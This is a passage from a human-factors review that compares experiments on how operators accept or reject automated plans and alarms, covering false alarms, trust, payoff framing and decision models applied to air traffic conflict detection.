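| Adviser | Reliability | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
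|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recommender with fuller reasoning | 65% | about 94% | 24% |
| Vehicle recommender with fuller reasoning | 90% | about 94% | 35% |
| Caskade, first experiment | 87.5% | 72% | 68% |
| Caskade, second experiment | 75% | 75% | 57% |

We can roughly estimate d′, a measure of how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, by counting accepted correct advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. It is about 2 for the vehicle recommender, but only 0.1 for the first Caskade experiment, where students could hardly tell good advice from bad, and 0.5 for the second.

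People in the vehicle task had up to a minute and all the numbers they needed to check the recommendation, while Caskade's users had to judge the paths of two moving ships by eye. A controller looking at a flagged route could be in either situation, depending on how much of the underlying data her display shows and how busy she is.

Over the 32 turns in the first Caskade experiment, the average student rejected about eight correct recommendations and accepted about three wrong ones. Students therefore chose the right direction at most 67% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have been right 87.5% of the time. In the second experiment, they were right at most 67% of the time, compared with 75% for always following the advice. People can thus reject many sound plans even without false alarms, so any study of false alarms needs a baseline rejection rate measured without them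 to avoid attributing these rejections to the detector.

Students in the second experiment rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice, but not necessarily because they noticed the errors. Caskade made mistakes only on problems of moderate or high difficulty, and students were less willing to follow its advice on the hardest problems. Difficulty alone could account for nearly a third of the difference, according to a rough estimate from the acceptance rates at each difficulty level.

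Students rejected some advice because it conflicted with the navigation rules they had learned, which favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they accepted 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left. In an earlier study, where the adviser did not account for the navigation rules, people accepted only 48% of left turns. A controller may similarly reject a sound route because it goes against a local habit, whatever the detector shows.

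Half of the students in the second experiment also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, which ranged from 65% on hard problems to 80% on easy ones. A low rating is a mild warning about the plan, but the ratings had no detectable effect on whether students accepted the recommendations. The range may have been too narrow to affect their choices.

Trust again predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, its correlation with acceptance was 0.45, so it accounted for only about 20% of the differences in acceptance between students. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected the use of automation. If false alarms lowered operators' trust in the planner, their acceptance of its routes might therefore fall much less.

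### When the system keeps offering new plans

Automated planners can also disturb operators by prompting them too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) studied people who supervised a network of different types of uncrewed vehicles. The software prompted them to consider new schedules at one of three rates.

Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse overall performance. Operators who performed poorly tended to disagree with the software about when a new schedule was worth considering. Some ignored its prompts and replanned often on their own, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators with video game experience cooperated more with the software and performed better.

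A prompt that leads to no useful change interrupts the operator much as a false alarm does. However, the study varied how often prompts appeared, not how many were worthwhile, and agreeing to consider a schedule isn't the same as accepting it. Ignoring prompts was also only correlated with poor results. Poor performers had more negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft in general, so they might have struggled with any version of the system.

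Still, the study shows another drawback of rejecting automated plans. An operator who replaces a schedule herself may have to keep adjusting it, so R can include a lot of later work.

### A warning about the best available plan

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, had 12 airline pilots act as ground operators who had to divert six aircraft at a time to new airports. A planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. The software could also show a warning about its own recommendation, so this study came closer to the choice between a planner and a detector.

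In some scenarios, the pilots saw only the recommendation and basic information. In others, they also saw the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, with or without an explanation. That chance was at least 80% for half of the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the others. The planner always recommended the runway it calculated to have the lowest risk.

The researchers recorded whether pilots checked the weather reports and charts behind a recommendation, and whether they looked at other options.

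| | Checked the data behind the plan | Looked at other options |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate shown | 61–65% | 73–74% |
| Estimate shown, low risk | 28–34% | 37–38% |
| Estimate shown, high risk | 41–44% | 76–78% |

When the estimate showed a high risk, pilots checked the underlying data less often than they did with no estimate, but looked for alternatives just as often. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the risk estimate but were not convinced that the planner had found the best way to avoid the risk. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, people can trust one function of a system and doubt another, unlike the participants in the gauge experiment.

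Pilots accepted between 79% and 95% of the low-risk recommendations, depending on the display, and between 73% and 86% of the high-risk ones (p = 0.046). All of these recommendations were the options the planner rated best. The study has no acceptance rate for bad plans because it never deliberately had the planner recommend one.

The pilots who rejected a high-risk recommendation chose a runway that the planner rated as even riskier. They could have had good reasons, since pilots said in interviews that they also cared about the distance to an airport and whether it had facilities for their airline. But the result shows a problem with judging a plan by its alarm alone, because the cost of rejection, R, must include the risk of whatever replaces the plan. For example, a warning that one runway offers a 55% chance of landing at the first attempt is no reason to reject it if the next best runway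 offers 45%.

Conflict detectors create the same problem if they check only the proposed route. A controller may reject a flagged shortcut and leave the aircraft on its filed route, which could also have a conflict. Comparing the alarms on both routes would be more useful than looking at either route's alarms alone.

### Separating the planner from the detector

None of these experiments varied the reliability of a planner and a separate detector independently. RoboLeader and Caskade combined the two functions. The vehicle recommender had no detector, and the diversion planner's risk estimates weren't false alarms. Any conclusion about how a noisy detector affects the use of a good planner therefore has to come from combining evidence from different tasks.

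Given that evidence, when operators fear a conflict and can't easily check an alarm, the most likely harm is that they will reject sound plans. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Caskade's users rejected at least a quarter of its correct recommendations even without any alarm. Operators who already doubt a route could find it hard to dismiss a false alarm that supports their doubt.

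Even so, operators may ignore the detector more often with automated plans than they did in the control-room experiments. An operator who heeds an alarm may have to find a new route, while accepting the flagged route takes a single click, and busy operators have the strongest reason to choose the easier option.

Of the three effects, the spread of distrust from the detector to the planner has the weakest evidence. Distrust spread between similar gauges, but the pilots in the diversion study seemed to judge two functions of one tool separately. This effect would also be the hardest to notice in practice, because supervisors are more likely to review decisions about flagged routes than the rejection of a few unflagged ones.

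An experiment could separate these effects by pairing a good or a poor planner with a detector that gives few or many false alarms. The planners could differ in how often a promised four-minute saving turns out to be real. They shouldn't differ in how many conflicts their routes contain, because that would also change the detector's PPV. The experiment would then need a final block of plans with the detector switched off. If participants who had heard many false alarms still accepted fewer of the good planner's routes than those who had heard few, their distrust of the detector would have spread to the planner.

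## How do operators respond when accepting or rejecting becomes more costly?

Under the expected-cost rule, an operator should reject a flagged plan when the chance of a conflict exceeds R/L, so a change in R or L should shift her behaviour by a predictable amount. Several experiments varied the stakes or the story that went with them, which allows a comparison between people's choices and the rule. Few of these experiments involved automated plans. In some, participants screened baggage, and searching a bag corresponds to rejecting a plan.

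### Sixteen times the stakes at a baggage scanner

In *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*, Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan asked 90 people to look at 360 images for three seconds each and decide whether to search the container or let it pass. Some looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and others looked for fruit among vegetables. One image in five contained a target. Nobody had an automated aid, so the experiment measured only the participants' own criterion for deciding to search.

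Each participant worked under one of three sets of payoffs, in points:

| | Search, target present | Pass, target present | Search, no target | Pass, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for hits | +350 | −50 | −24 | +1 |
| Losses for misses | +50 | −350 | −24 | +1 |
| Equal | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The payoffs in the first two rows reward the same behaviour, although the numbers differ. In both, finding a target is worth 400 points more than missing it, and passing a harmless bag is worth 25 points more than searching it. To earn the most points, a participant should have searched whenever the chance of a target was above 25/425, or about 6%. Under the equal payoffs, the threshold was 50%.

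Lacson and colleagues report the natural logarithm of β, the response criterion defined earlier. The last two columns of the next table convert it into how likely a target had to be before participants searched.

| | Best ln β | Observed ln β | Best dividing line | Observed dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for hits | −1.39 | 1.55 | 6% | 54% |
| Losses for misses | −1.39 | 1.03 | 6% | 41% |
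| Equal | 1.39 | 1.71 | 50% | 58% |

Compared with the equal payoffs, the gain payoffs made targets 16 times as important relative to harmless bags, but had no statistically significant effect on the criterion. The loss payoffs did have an effect, but only about a quarter as large as it should have been. By a rough calculation from the averages, both groups would have earned more points by searching every bag without looking at it.

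The participants came back the next day to look for unfamiliar targets, with the points hidden. All three groups required even more evidence before searching, and the loss group was still the most willing to search.

Lacson and colleagues attribute the difference between gains and losses to framing, meaning that people choose differently when the same problem is described in terms of losses instead of gains. They describe the loss group as risk-seeking. But searching was the safer option for that group, because searching a bag could lose them at most 24 points, while passing one could lose them 350. For the gain group, searching was the riskier option, with 350 points to win. People who disliked risk would have searched more under the loss payoffs, so the experiment can't separate framing from risk attitude.

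The group with loss payoffs was also less sensitive, with a d′ of 1.94 compared with 2.31 for the gain group. If the evidence was normally distributed, each group found about two thirds of the targets, but the loss group searched about twice as many harmless bags. A controller who fears punishment for missed conflicts could similarly reject more conflict-free routes without avoiding more conflicts.

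The task's cover story mattered about as much as the switch from gains to losses. People looking for weapons had an average ln β of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for people looking for fruit, although both groups could earn and lose the same points. Imagining a bomb or knife apparently made a miss feel worse than its penalty in points.

### Do people aim for points or for goals?

Instructions can also change behaviour without any money. *The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning*, by Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which people used an automated aid to monitor a simulated industrial process. Some were told to minimise misses and false alarms, and others to maximise hits and correct rejections. These goals are equivalent, since every avoided miss is a hit and every avoided false alarm is a correct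 rejection. The negative wording made people rely more on the aid's silence, and the positive wording made them rely on it less. Giving people information about the aid's reliability increased their compliance with its alarms.

That experiment resembles the work of an operator with a conflict detector more than the other framing studies do. But Brennan and colleagues point out that participants gained and lost nothing by their decisions, and that no group received neutral instructions. Participants also couldn't do the task without the aid. An operator who can look at radar tracks doesn't have to rely on the detector's silence, so she might respond differently to the same wording.

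Brennan and colleagues therefore added real incentives to a baggage-screening task. They used the three sets of payoffs from the 2008 experiment and added two groups that received no points. The researchers didn't show one of these two groups pictures of the weapons before each block, so its members had to work out the targets themselves. Again, one bag in five contained a weapon, and the best dividing line was 6% under the gain and loss payoffs and 50% under the equal ones. The next day, the researchers tested everyone on unfamiliar weapons.

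| Training | Weapons found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Gains for hits | 61% | 60% |
| Losses for misses | 56% | 27% |
| Equal payoffs | 51% | 20% |
| No points | 48% | 23% |
| No points, no pictures | 66% | 12% |

The gain group searched harmless bags almost as often as bags with weapons. Its members took 3.6 seconds over their false alarms, compared with 1.5 seconds for the group that trained itself. The incentive seems to have led to extra effort, but little of that effort went into telling the bags apart.

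Brennan and colleagues conclude that penalties for misses worked better than rewards for hits because they kept false alarms down. In the payoff table, though, false alarms carried only a small penalty. At these hit and false-alarm rates, the gain group would earn about 28 points per bag under its training payoffs, but would earn 51 by searching every bag. The loss group would lose about 30 points per bag, but only nine by searching every bag. Both groups searched too little, and the loss group was further from the best rate.

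The results also conflict with those of Lacson and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to search under the loss payoffs than under the gain payoffs. Both studies used the same point values, base rate and bonus of up to $7. The later study's results are less certain than its size suggests, since 130 people took part but the test statistics correspond to only 78. Because nearly identical incentives produced such different results, neither study is a good basis for predicting whether rewards or penalties would make a controller more willing to reject routes.

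Perhaps the clearest result is that the fifth group, which had no points at stake, found the most weapons and searched the fewest harmless bags. If that result holds up, changing the training can improve people's decisions more than changing the payoffs.

### A more frightening reason to check

Operators can also respond to higher stakes by checking more. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students who had one second to look for the digit 3 in a blurred image. An automated cue indicated whether the digit was there. The students could then answer immediately or look at the image for another three seconds first.

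A correct answer earned ten points, a wrong answer lost ten, and taking a second look lost two. A second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If a student's only evidence was a cue that was right 80% of the time, the second look had to make her more than 90% accurate, or more than 70% accurate if the cue was right 60% of the time.

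Each student used one of three systems, and the researchers described the task for each system in two ways. In the high-risk version, students were screening for cancer with an "alarm system" that showed red and green cues. In the low-risk version, they were sorting two types of tissue with a "decision aid" that showed dark blue and light blue cues. The points were the same in both versions, so a student who cared only about points should have checked equally often in each.

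| System | Target cues that were right (PPV) | No-target cues that were right (NPV) | Effect of the high-risk story on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | Little change |
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% | Large increase |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% | Little change |

Students whose system was prone to false alarms checked more than any other group under the cancer story and less than any other under the tissue story. Under the cancer story, they often checked both kinds of cue, even though their no-target cues were as reliable as the neutral system's. This resembles Wiczorek and colleagues' earlier finding that false alarms can make people doubt an all-clear, and suggests the doubt depends on how dangerous a miss seems.

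The effect was modest (partial η² of 0.09 for the interaction between story and system), and Wiczorek and Meyer advise interpreting it cautiously. They don't know why the story made so little difference with the other two systems. The high-risk version also changed the colours and the system's name, and a red cue from an alarm system may prompt people to check whatever the story.

Students also checked no-target cues more often than target cues overall, even with the neutral system, where both were equally reliable. They seemed to be trying harder to avoid misses than false alarms, although each lost ten points. An operator with a conflict detector would do worse by following the same habit, because the unflagged plans in the 1,000-plan example weren't worth checking even with L = 100.

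### A three-point price for taking control

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) penalized participants for rejecting an automated choice. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated uncrewed aircraft that searched for targets at one of two locations. Participants saw the weather and the number of targets at each location. They could let the aircraft choose or give up three points to choose the location themselves. Participants with more points had a chance of an extra $10.

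| | Search succeeds | Search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Let the aircraft choose | Points for its location | 0 |
| Take control | Points for the participant's location, minus 3 | −3 |

Taking control was worthwhile only if the participant's location was better than the aircraft's by more than three points on average. As an invented example, suppose a clear-weather location offers 10 points, a thunderstorm location offers 12, and the aircraft is about to choose the thunderstorm. The more capable version of the aircraft always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. The clear location is then worth only about two points more on average, so the participant should let the aircraft proceed. The less capable version succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in a thunderstorm, so she should take control.

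Xie and colleagues don't report how often participants paid to take control, but their regression allows a rough estimate for the 200 people who knew they were working with a robot. At the average ratings of the aircraft in the search task, a typical participant in this group would have taken control about a third of the time.

People were less likely to take control if they rated the aircraft as capable, but their choice also depended on whether they thought it shared their attitude to risk. As a person's rating of the aircraft's appetite for risk goes from lowest to highest, the model's estimated chance of that person taking control rises from about 15% to 51% if they preferred the safer location and falls from about 65% to 17% if they preferred the riskier one.

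This is broadly the best response to the payoffs, since a participant gains nothing by paying to overrule an aircraft that would make the same choice. It also means a participant could reject a plan from an aircraft she considered competent. A controller might likewise reject a plan from a planner that saves fuel by sending aircraft through sectors she wants to keep clear.

The other 200 participants believed that another person was choosing the location. They reported more trust in their partner but didn't delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32). A model based only on reported trust predicted decisions considerably worse than one that included capability and attitude to risk.

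The deduction was always three points, so the experiment shows what made people willing to lose those points but not how many would have become unwilling at six. It also left out most of the effort of rejecting a plan in practice, because participants only had to choose a location to take control.

People may not treat effort and points as interchangeable. Adding a third task discouraged the control-room students described earlier from checking much more than making the check longer did. If the same is true of rejections, how much other work the operator has could matter more than how long a rejection takes.

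### Paying $5 to avoid losing $20

An economics experiment comes closest to the expected-cost rule. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people, mostly students, $25 each and told them the chance that a randomly drawn ball would be black. If the ball was black, they lost $20 unless they had bought protection.

| | Black ball | White ball |
|---|---|---|
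| Buy protection | −$5 | −$5 |
| Don't buy protection | −$20 | $0 |

These costs are the same as the earlier operator's, with L = $20 and R = $5. A person who maximises expected earnings should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above 25%. Without any warning, 13% of participants bought it when the chance was 10%, and 70% bought it when the chance was 30%.

Participants then decided whether to buy protection after a warning or an all-clear. The signal came from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said the ball was black and some always said it was white. Participants knew how many of each kind were in the group, so they could work out how often the signal would be wrong.

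| Errors the signal could make | Bought after a warning | Best rate | Bought after an all-clear | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| False alarms only | 81% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| Misses only | 86% | 100% | 24% | 6% |
| Both | 88% | 92% | 41% | 8% |

False alarms made people trust the all-clear less, but barely changed how often they heeded a warning. A signal whose only possible errors were false alarms never missed a black ball, so its all-clear was always right. Even so, 28% of participants paid $5 after an all-clear for protection they didn't need. When asked to estimate the chance of a black ball after this all-clear, participants overestimated it by 21 percentage points on average.

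Ugarov and colleagues suggest that many people don't distinguish false alarms from misses and consider only whether a signal is reliable. Of 206 participants who explained their decisions, 70 mentioned the presence or proportion of dishonest gremlins. One reported buying protection if there was even a single dishonest gremlin of either kind. Fear of misses can't fully explain this behaviour, because participants here had the information to work out that a miss was impossible. The same confusion may have contributed to the effect of false alarms on how people responded to silence in other experiments.

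The researchers also measured the most that each person would pay for a signal before receiving it. The value of a signal to someone who maximises expected earnings is the amount by which it reduces her average loss. With π as the chance of a black ball, F as the false-alarm rate and M as the miss rate, a signal worth following has the value:

Value = min(5, 20π) − 5 × [π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F] − 20πM

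The first term is the average loss without a signal, the second is the cost of protection after warnings, and the third is the loss from misses. If the result is negative, the signal is worth nothing. The formula gives very different values to the same signal at different base rates:

| Signal | Value if 10% of balls are black | Value if 50% are black |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | $1.50 | $2.50 |
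| Warns about half of the white balls | $0 | $1.25 |
| Misses half of the black balls | $0.75 | $0 |

False alarms do more harm when black balls are rare because more white balls can trigger them. Participants largely overlooked this. At each base rate, an increase in false alarms lowered the price they offered by about as much as an equal increase in misses.

When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, participants paid on average $0.61 too much for signals whose only errors were false alarms. When it was 30% or 50%, they paid about $0.44 too little for them, although the evidence was weaker. In general, they paid too much for poor signals and too little for good ones. In 295 of 1,242 cases, participants offered money for a signal that would not have changed their decision.

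Risk attitude explains only part of this. Ugarov and colleagues classified people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving by how soon they bought protection without a signal. Risk-averse people adjusted their offers for worse signals about as much as they should have, while the other two groups adjusted too little. After the researchers accounted for risk attitude and for mistakes in estimating probabilities, people still reacted too little to false alarms when black balls were rare and too little to misses when black balls were common.

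Because conflicts are rare, anyone who chooses a detector only by its hit rate and false-alarm rate will tend to overvalue one that gives many false alarms. The detector in the 1,000-plan example is worth nothing to the operator with L = 20, but such a buyer might still consider it good.

### Small stakes and rare accidents

A laboratory can reproduce the ratio between two costs, but not their size. In the study by Lacson and colleagues, the bonus was at most $7 for 540 images, of which 108 contained a target. Even if the bonus had depended only on finding targets, each one would have been worth about six cents. Ugarov and colleagues used larger amounts, but the $20 loss counted only if that round was randomly selected from the 24 that each person played.

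Larger stakes might make people calculate more carefully. They might also make people more afraid of misses, as the weapon and cancer stories did without any extra money. If an operator already rejected too many plans, more careful calculation would move her closer to the best policy, but more fear of misses would make her reject even more plans. The laboratory results therefore don't show whether real stakes would improve her decisions overall.

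The rarity of accidents is probably a bigger problem than their severity. The baggage screeners saw a target in one image out of five and learned at once if they had missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 accepted conflicts ends in an accident. If 2% of plans contain a conflict, an operator who accepted every plan would cause an accident once in 500,000 plans on average. Any rejection would make work for her immediately, but she would almost certainly never learn from experience how bad an accident is.

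People's insurance choices in the laboratory can differ from their choices about rare disasters. Ugarov and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout in which people did not underinsure against unlikely losses. They also cite work reporting that, outside the laboratory, people on average buy too little insurance against rare natural disasters, and that demand rises just after a disaster. An operator's willingness to reject flagged plans might similarly jump after an accident and then fade, even if neither the detector nor the true risk has changed.

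People can also give more weight to a small daily inconvenience than to a remote danger. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. The 2010 blowout killed 11 workers, and the disabled alarm may have contributed to the death toll. An experiment with targets worth six cents could not have shown how the crew would weigh their sleep against an explosion that none of them had experienced.

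## Which models predict what operators do?

The expected-cost rule identifies the best choice, but people in experiments often depart from it. Researchers have therefore built models of how people actually choose. A good one would let a designer estimate the effect of extra false alarms before anyone uses the detector. There are four main kinds:

| Kind of model | Inputs | Mechanism | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
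| Contingent criterion | The operator's own sensitivity and the detector's error rates | She demands less evidence of a conflict after an alarm and more after silence | How often she reports a conflict |
| Evidence accumulation | Choices and response times from many decisions | Evidence for each answer builds up until one reaches a threshold, and advice changes the speed | Choices and response times |
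| Trust over time | The automation's successes and failures | Each outcome raises or lowers trust | Trust ratings or, in some versions, use of the automation |
| Adaptation to the best strategy | PPV, NPV, payoffs and the cost of checking | Practice moves people towards the most profitable response | How often people heed, dismiss or check |

### Half the ideal shift

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model uses the two response criteria described earlier, one for alarms and one for silence. If H is the detector's hit rate, the pair's joint hit rate is:

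Joint hit rate = H × h(alarm) + (1 − H) × h(silence)

Here h(alarm) is the share of real conflicts that the operator reports when the alarm has sounded, and h(silence) is the share she reports when it hasn't. The joint false-alarm rate has the same form. In the optimal version of the model, both criteria come from the earlier formula for β. In the fitted version, researchers estimate them from people's decisions.

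Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with the optimal strategy and six others. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. The dominant colour made up only about 52% of the dots. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence.

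The next table shows each strategy's predicted sensitivity minus the sensitivity people achieved with the aid. A positive number means people did worse than the strategy predicts.

| Strategy | How the person and the aid reach an answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both sources' evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive one | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Average both sources' evidence equally | 0.92 |
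| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the person's criterion by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Either one reports | Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Let the more sensitive of the two decide every time | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Adopt the aid's answer 93% of the time, at random | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Toss a coin after every disagreement | −0.27 |

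The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.54, but they would still have done better by letting whichever was more sensitive, usually the aid, make every decision. Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was made no detectable difference.

Probability matching predicted people's sensitivity most closely, so Bartlett and McCarley suggest it as a rough forecasting tool for designers. But people were probably not using that strategy, because they overruled the aid more often than it predicts. When the researchers fitted the contingent-criterion model, they found that people had moved their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The average criterion was −0.54 after the aid indicated "orange" and 0.60 after it indicated "blue", while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19.

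In the 1,000-plan example, a shift of half the ideal size would greatly increase the number of true alarms that an operator dismisses. Suppose the operator with L = 20 and R = 5 can't fully check a flagged plan but can distinguish conflicts from sound plans by herself with a d′ of 2. As calculated earlier, the likelihood ratio at which she should reject a plan is 16.3 without a detector and 1.7 after an alarm. The halfway point on the model's logarithmic scale is 5.3.

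| Criterion after an alarm | Evidence ratio required | True alarms dismissed, out of 19 | False alarms heeded, out of 98 | Total loss on flagged plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal shift | 1.7 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 211 |
| Half the ideal shift | 5.3 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 235 |
| No shift | 16.3 | 12.4 | 0.8 | 285 |

An operator who makes half the ideal shift accepts almost twice as many flagged plans with real conflicts as one who makes the full shift, because she gives the alarm too little weight. A supervisor might call this a cry-wolf effect, though the calculation doesn't assume she has grown tired of false alarms.

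The same habit can also make an operator reject sound plans that the detector didn't flag. With L = 100 and no time for full checks, she should reject only one or two of the 882 plans of this kind. If she shifts her criterion only halfway when there is no alarm, she rejects about 12.

### Do people shift too little or sometimes just defer?

Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model that could explain these results without a half-sized shift. In this model, people settle disagreements by deferring to the aid with some fixed probability. People who shift their criterion should overrule the aid more often when their own evidence is clear, whereas people who defer at random should overrule it equally often on easy and hard images.

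The researchers scored each model on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for flexibility. Lower scores are better. The contingent-criterion model scored 2,375 and the best version of the deference model scored 2,374, which is effectively a tie. The researchers preferred the contingent-criterion model because the deference model fitted well only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, which they found implausible. That is a weak reason for choosing between models that fit equally well.

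*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) later found that people may do both. Participants judged numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. In the best-fitting model, they chose at random on each trial between shifting their criterion and deferring to the aid. If controllers did the same, they would sometimes weigh an alarm against the traffic they see and at other times heed it regardless of the traffic. Training them to weigh alarms correctly would then fix only some of their mistakes.

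People lose more by giving an aid too little weight when the aid is more reliable. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid because it deserved little weight anyway, but they used the better aids very inefficiently. A designer who improves a detector may therefore see less benefit than they would expect from its error rates.

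People can combine judgements better than this when they work with each other. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person with an aid. Part of the problem may therefore be how people treat advice from a machine, although two people can also discuss a case in ways that a person and an aid can't.

### What advice changes while a decision is forming

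Evidence-accumulation models predict how long a decision takes, which the contingent-criterion model doesn't. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted one to data from a simulated air traffic task. In their model, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer.

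In this race, advice can speed up the answer it recommends (excitation) or slow down the opposite answer (inhibition). The next table uses invented speeds and a threshold of 10 units for both answers, and leaves out the random variation in the real model.

| Advice | "Conflict", units per second | "No conflict", units per second | Answer and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | No conflict, 2.0 s |
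| "Conflict", by excitation | 6 | 5 | Conflict, 1.7 s |
| "Conflict", by inhibition | 4 | 3 | Conflict, 2.5 s |

Both mechanisms change the answer here, but they have different consequences for safety. Strong enough excitation could trigger a response even if the operator never looked at the aircraft. Inhibition can't do that, because the recommended answer still needs evidence from the display to reach its threshold.

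Twenty-four participants each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, and received advice that was 90% reliable on half of the pairs. They had eight seconds to decide whether two aircraft at the same altitude would pass within five nautical miles of each other. They were right 94% of the time when the advice was correct, compared with 89% on matching trials without advice. When the advice was wrong, they were right 73% of the time, and their correct answers took longer.

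The model fitted these results closely, and its estimates indicated that advice worked by inhibition. If so, a false alarm slows an operator even when she correctly dismisses it, because it inhibits the build-up of evidence that the aircraft are safe.

The two accuracy figures together imply that participants were right about 92% of the time with advice, slightly more than if they had always followed it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, however, did worse than their aid alone. The results may differ because Strickland and colleagues chose a task in which people and the aid were about equally accurate, which is when combining them helps most.

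The payments also discouraged blind agreement. Accepting wrong advice cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice, so a participant who followed all of it would have earned no bonus. Participants knew that accepting wrong advice carried a much larger penalty, but not exactly how large. The experiment can't show whether people would still use advice only to hold back the opposite answer if the penalty for agreeing with a false alarm were small.

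An aid's reliability also seems to affect how people use its advice. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a comparison of aids that were 75% and 95% reliable in a similar task. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but they counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. Those who did this more also trusted the aid more. An operator with a very reliable detector might therefore heed its rare false alarms even when she has little evidence of her own.

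These experiments resemble a controller's work more closely than judging coloured dots does, but the first one left out the hardest cases, in which aircraft pass each other at close to the five-mile limit. Its conflicting pairs passed within 1.5 miles of each other and its safe pairs at least 8.5 miles apart. Real detectors produce many of their false alarms near the limit. Fitting the model also takes hundreds of decisions from each person, and few operators see that many alarms with known outcomes.

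### Does trust predict what operators will do?

Accumulation models describe a single decision, while trust models follow an operator's attitude across many. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it from two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

Trust = α / (α + β)

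A success adds *s* to α, and a failure adds *f* to β. The starting totals and the values of *s* and *f* vary from person to person. For most people in the data, *f* was larger than *s*, so a failure usually lowered trust by more than a success raised it.

As an example, suppose α is 100, β is 50, *s* is 20 and *f* is 50. Trust starts at 0.67. A success raises it to 0.71, while a failure lowers it to 0.50. After much more experience, when α is 1,000 and β is 500, trust is again 0.67, but a failure lowers it only to 0.65. If the automation succeeds a share *r* of the time, trust eventually settles at:

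rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With these weights, a 90% reliable aid ends up with a trust score of 0.78, and a 70% reliable aid ends up with 0.48.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, although the researchers had adapted the older models to use only the drones' record of success and failure. The model worked poorly for people whose trust kept fluctuating. A few others almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

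The model is less suitable for predicting the effects of false alarms. It treats all errors alike, so a false alarm and a miss lower trust equally. It also assumes that the person learns right away whether the automation was correct. A controller who rejects a flagged route usually doesn't find out whether the alarm was correct, so the model couldn't update her trust. Its output is a trust rating, and such ratings have repeatedly predicted behaviour poorly.

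Gao and Lee (2006) extended decision field theory to model the decision to use automation. In that theory, a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice. In their version, the operator weighs her trust in the automation against her confidence in her own ability. The model implies that a confident controller could dismiss a conflict detector's alarms when a less confident colleague would heed them, even if both trusted the detector equally.

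*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested a simple form of the idea that people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves. Eighty students judged whether a product was faulty from the length of a bar, first alone and then with a red or green cue from an automated system. Their sensitivity (d′) when working alone was 1.79. Half then worked with a better system (d′ = 2.6) and half with a worse one (d′ = 1.05). If people do make this comparison, those with more trust should follow the cues more, and those with more self-confidence should follow them less.

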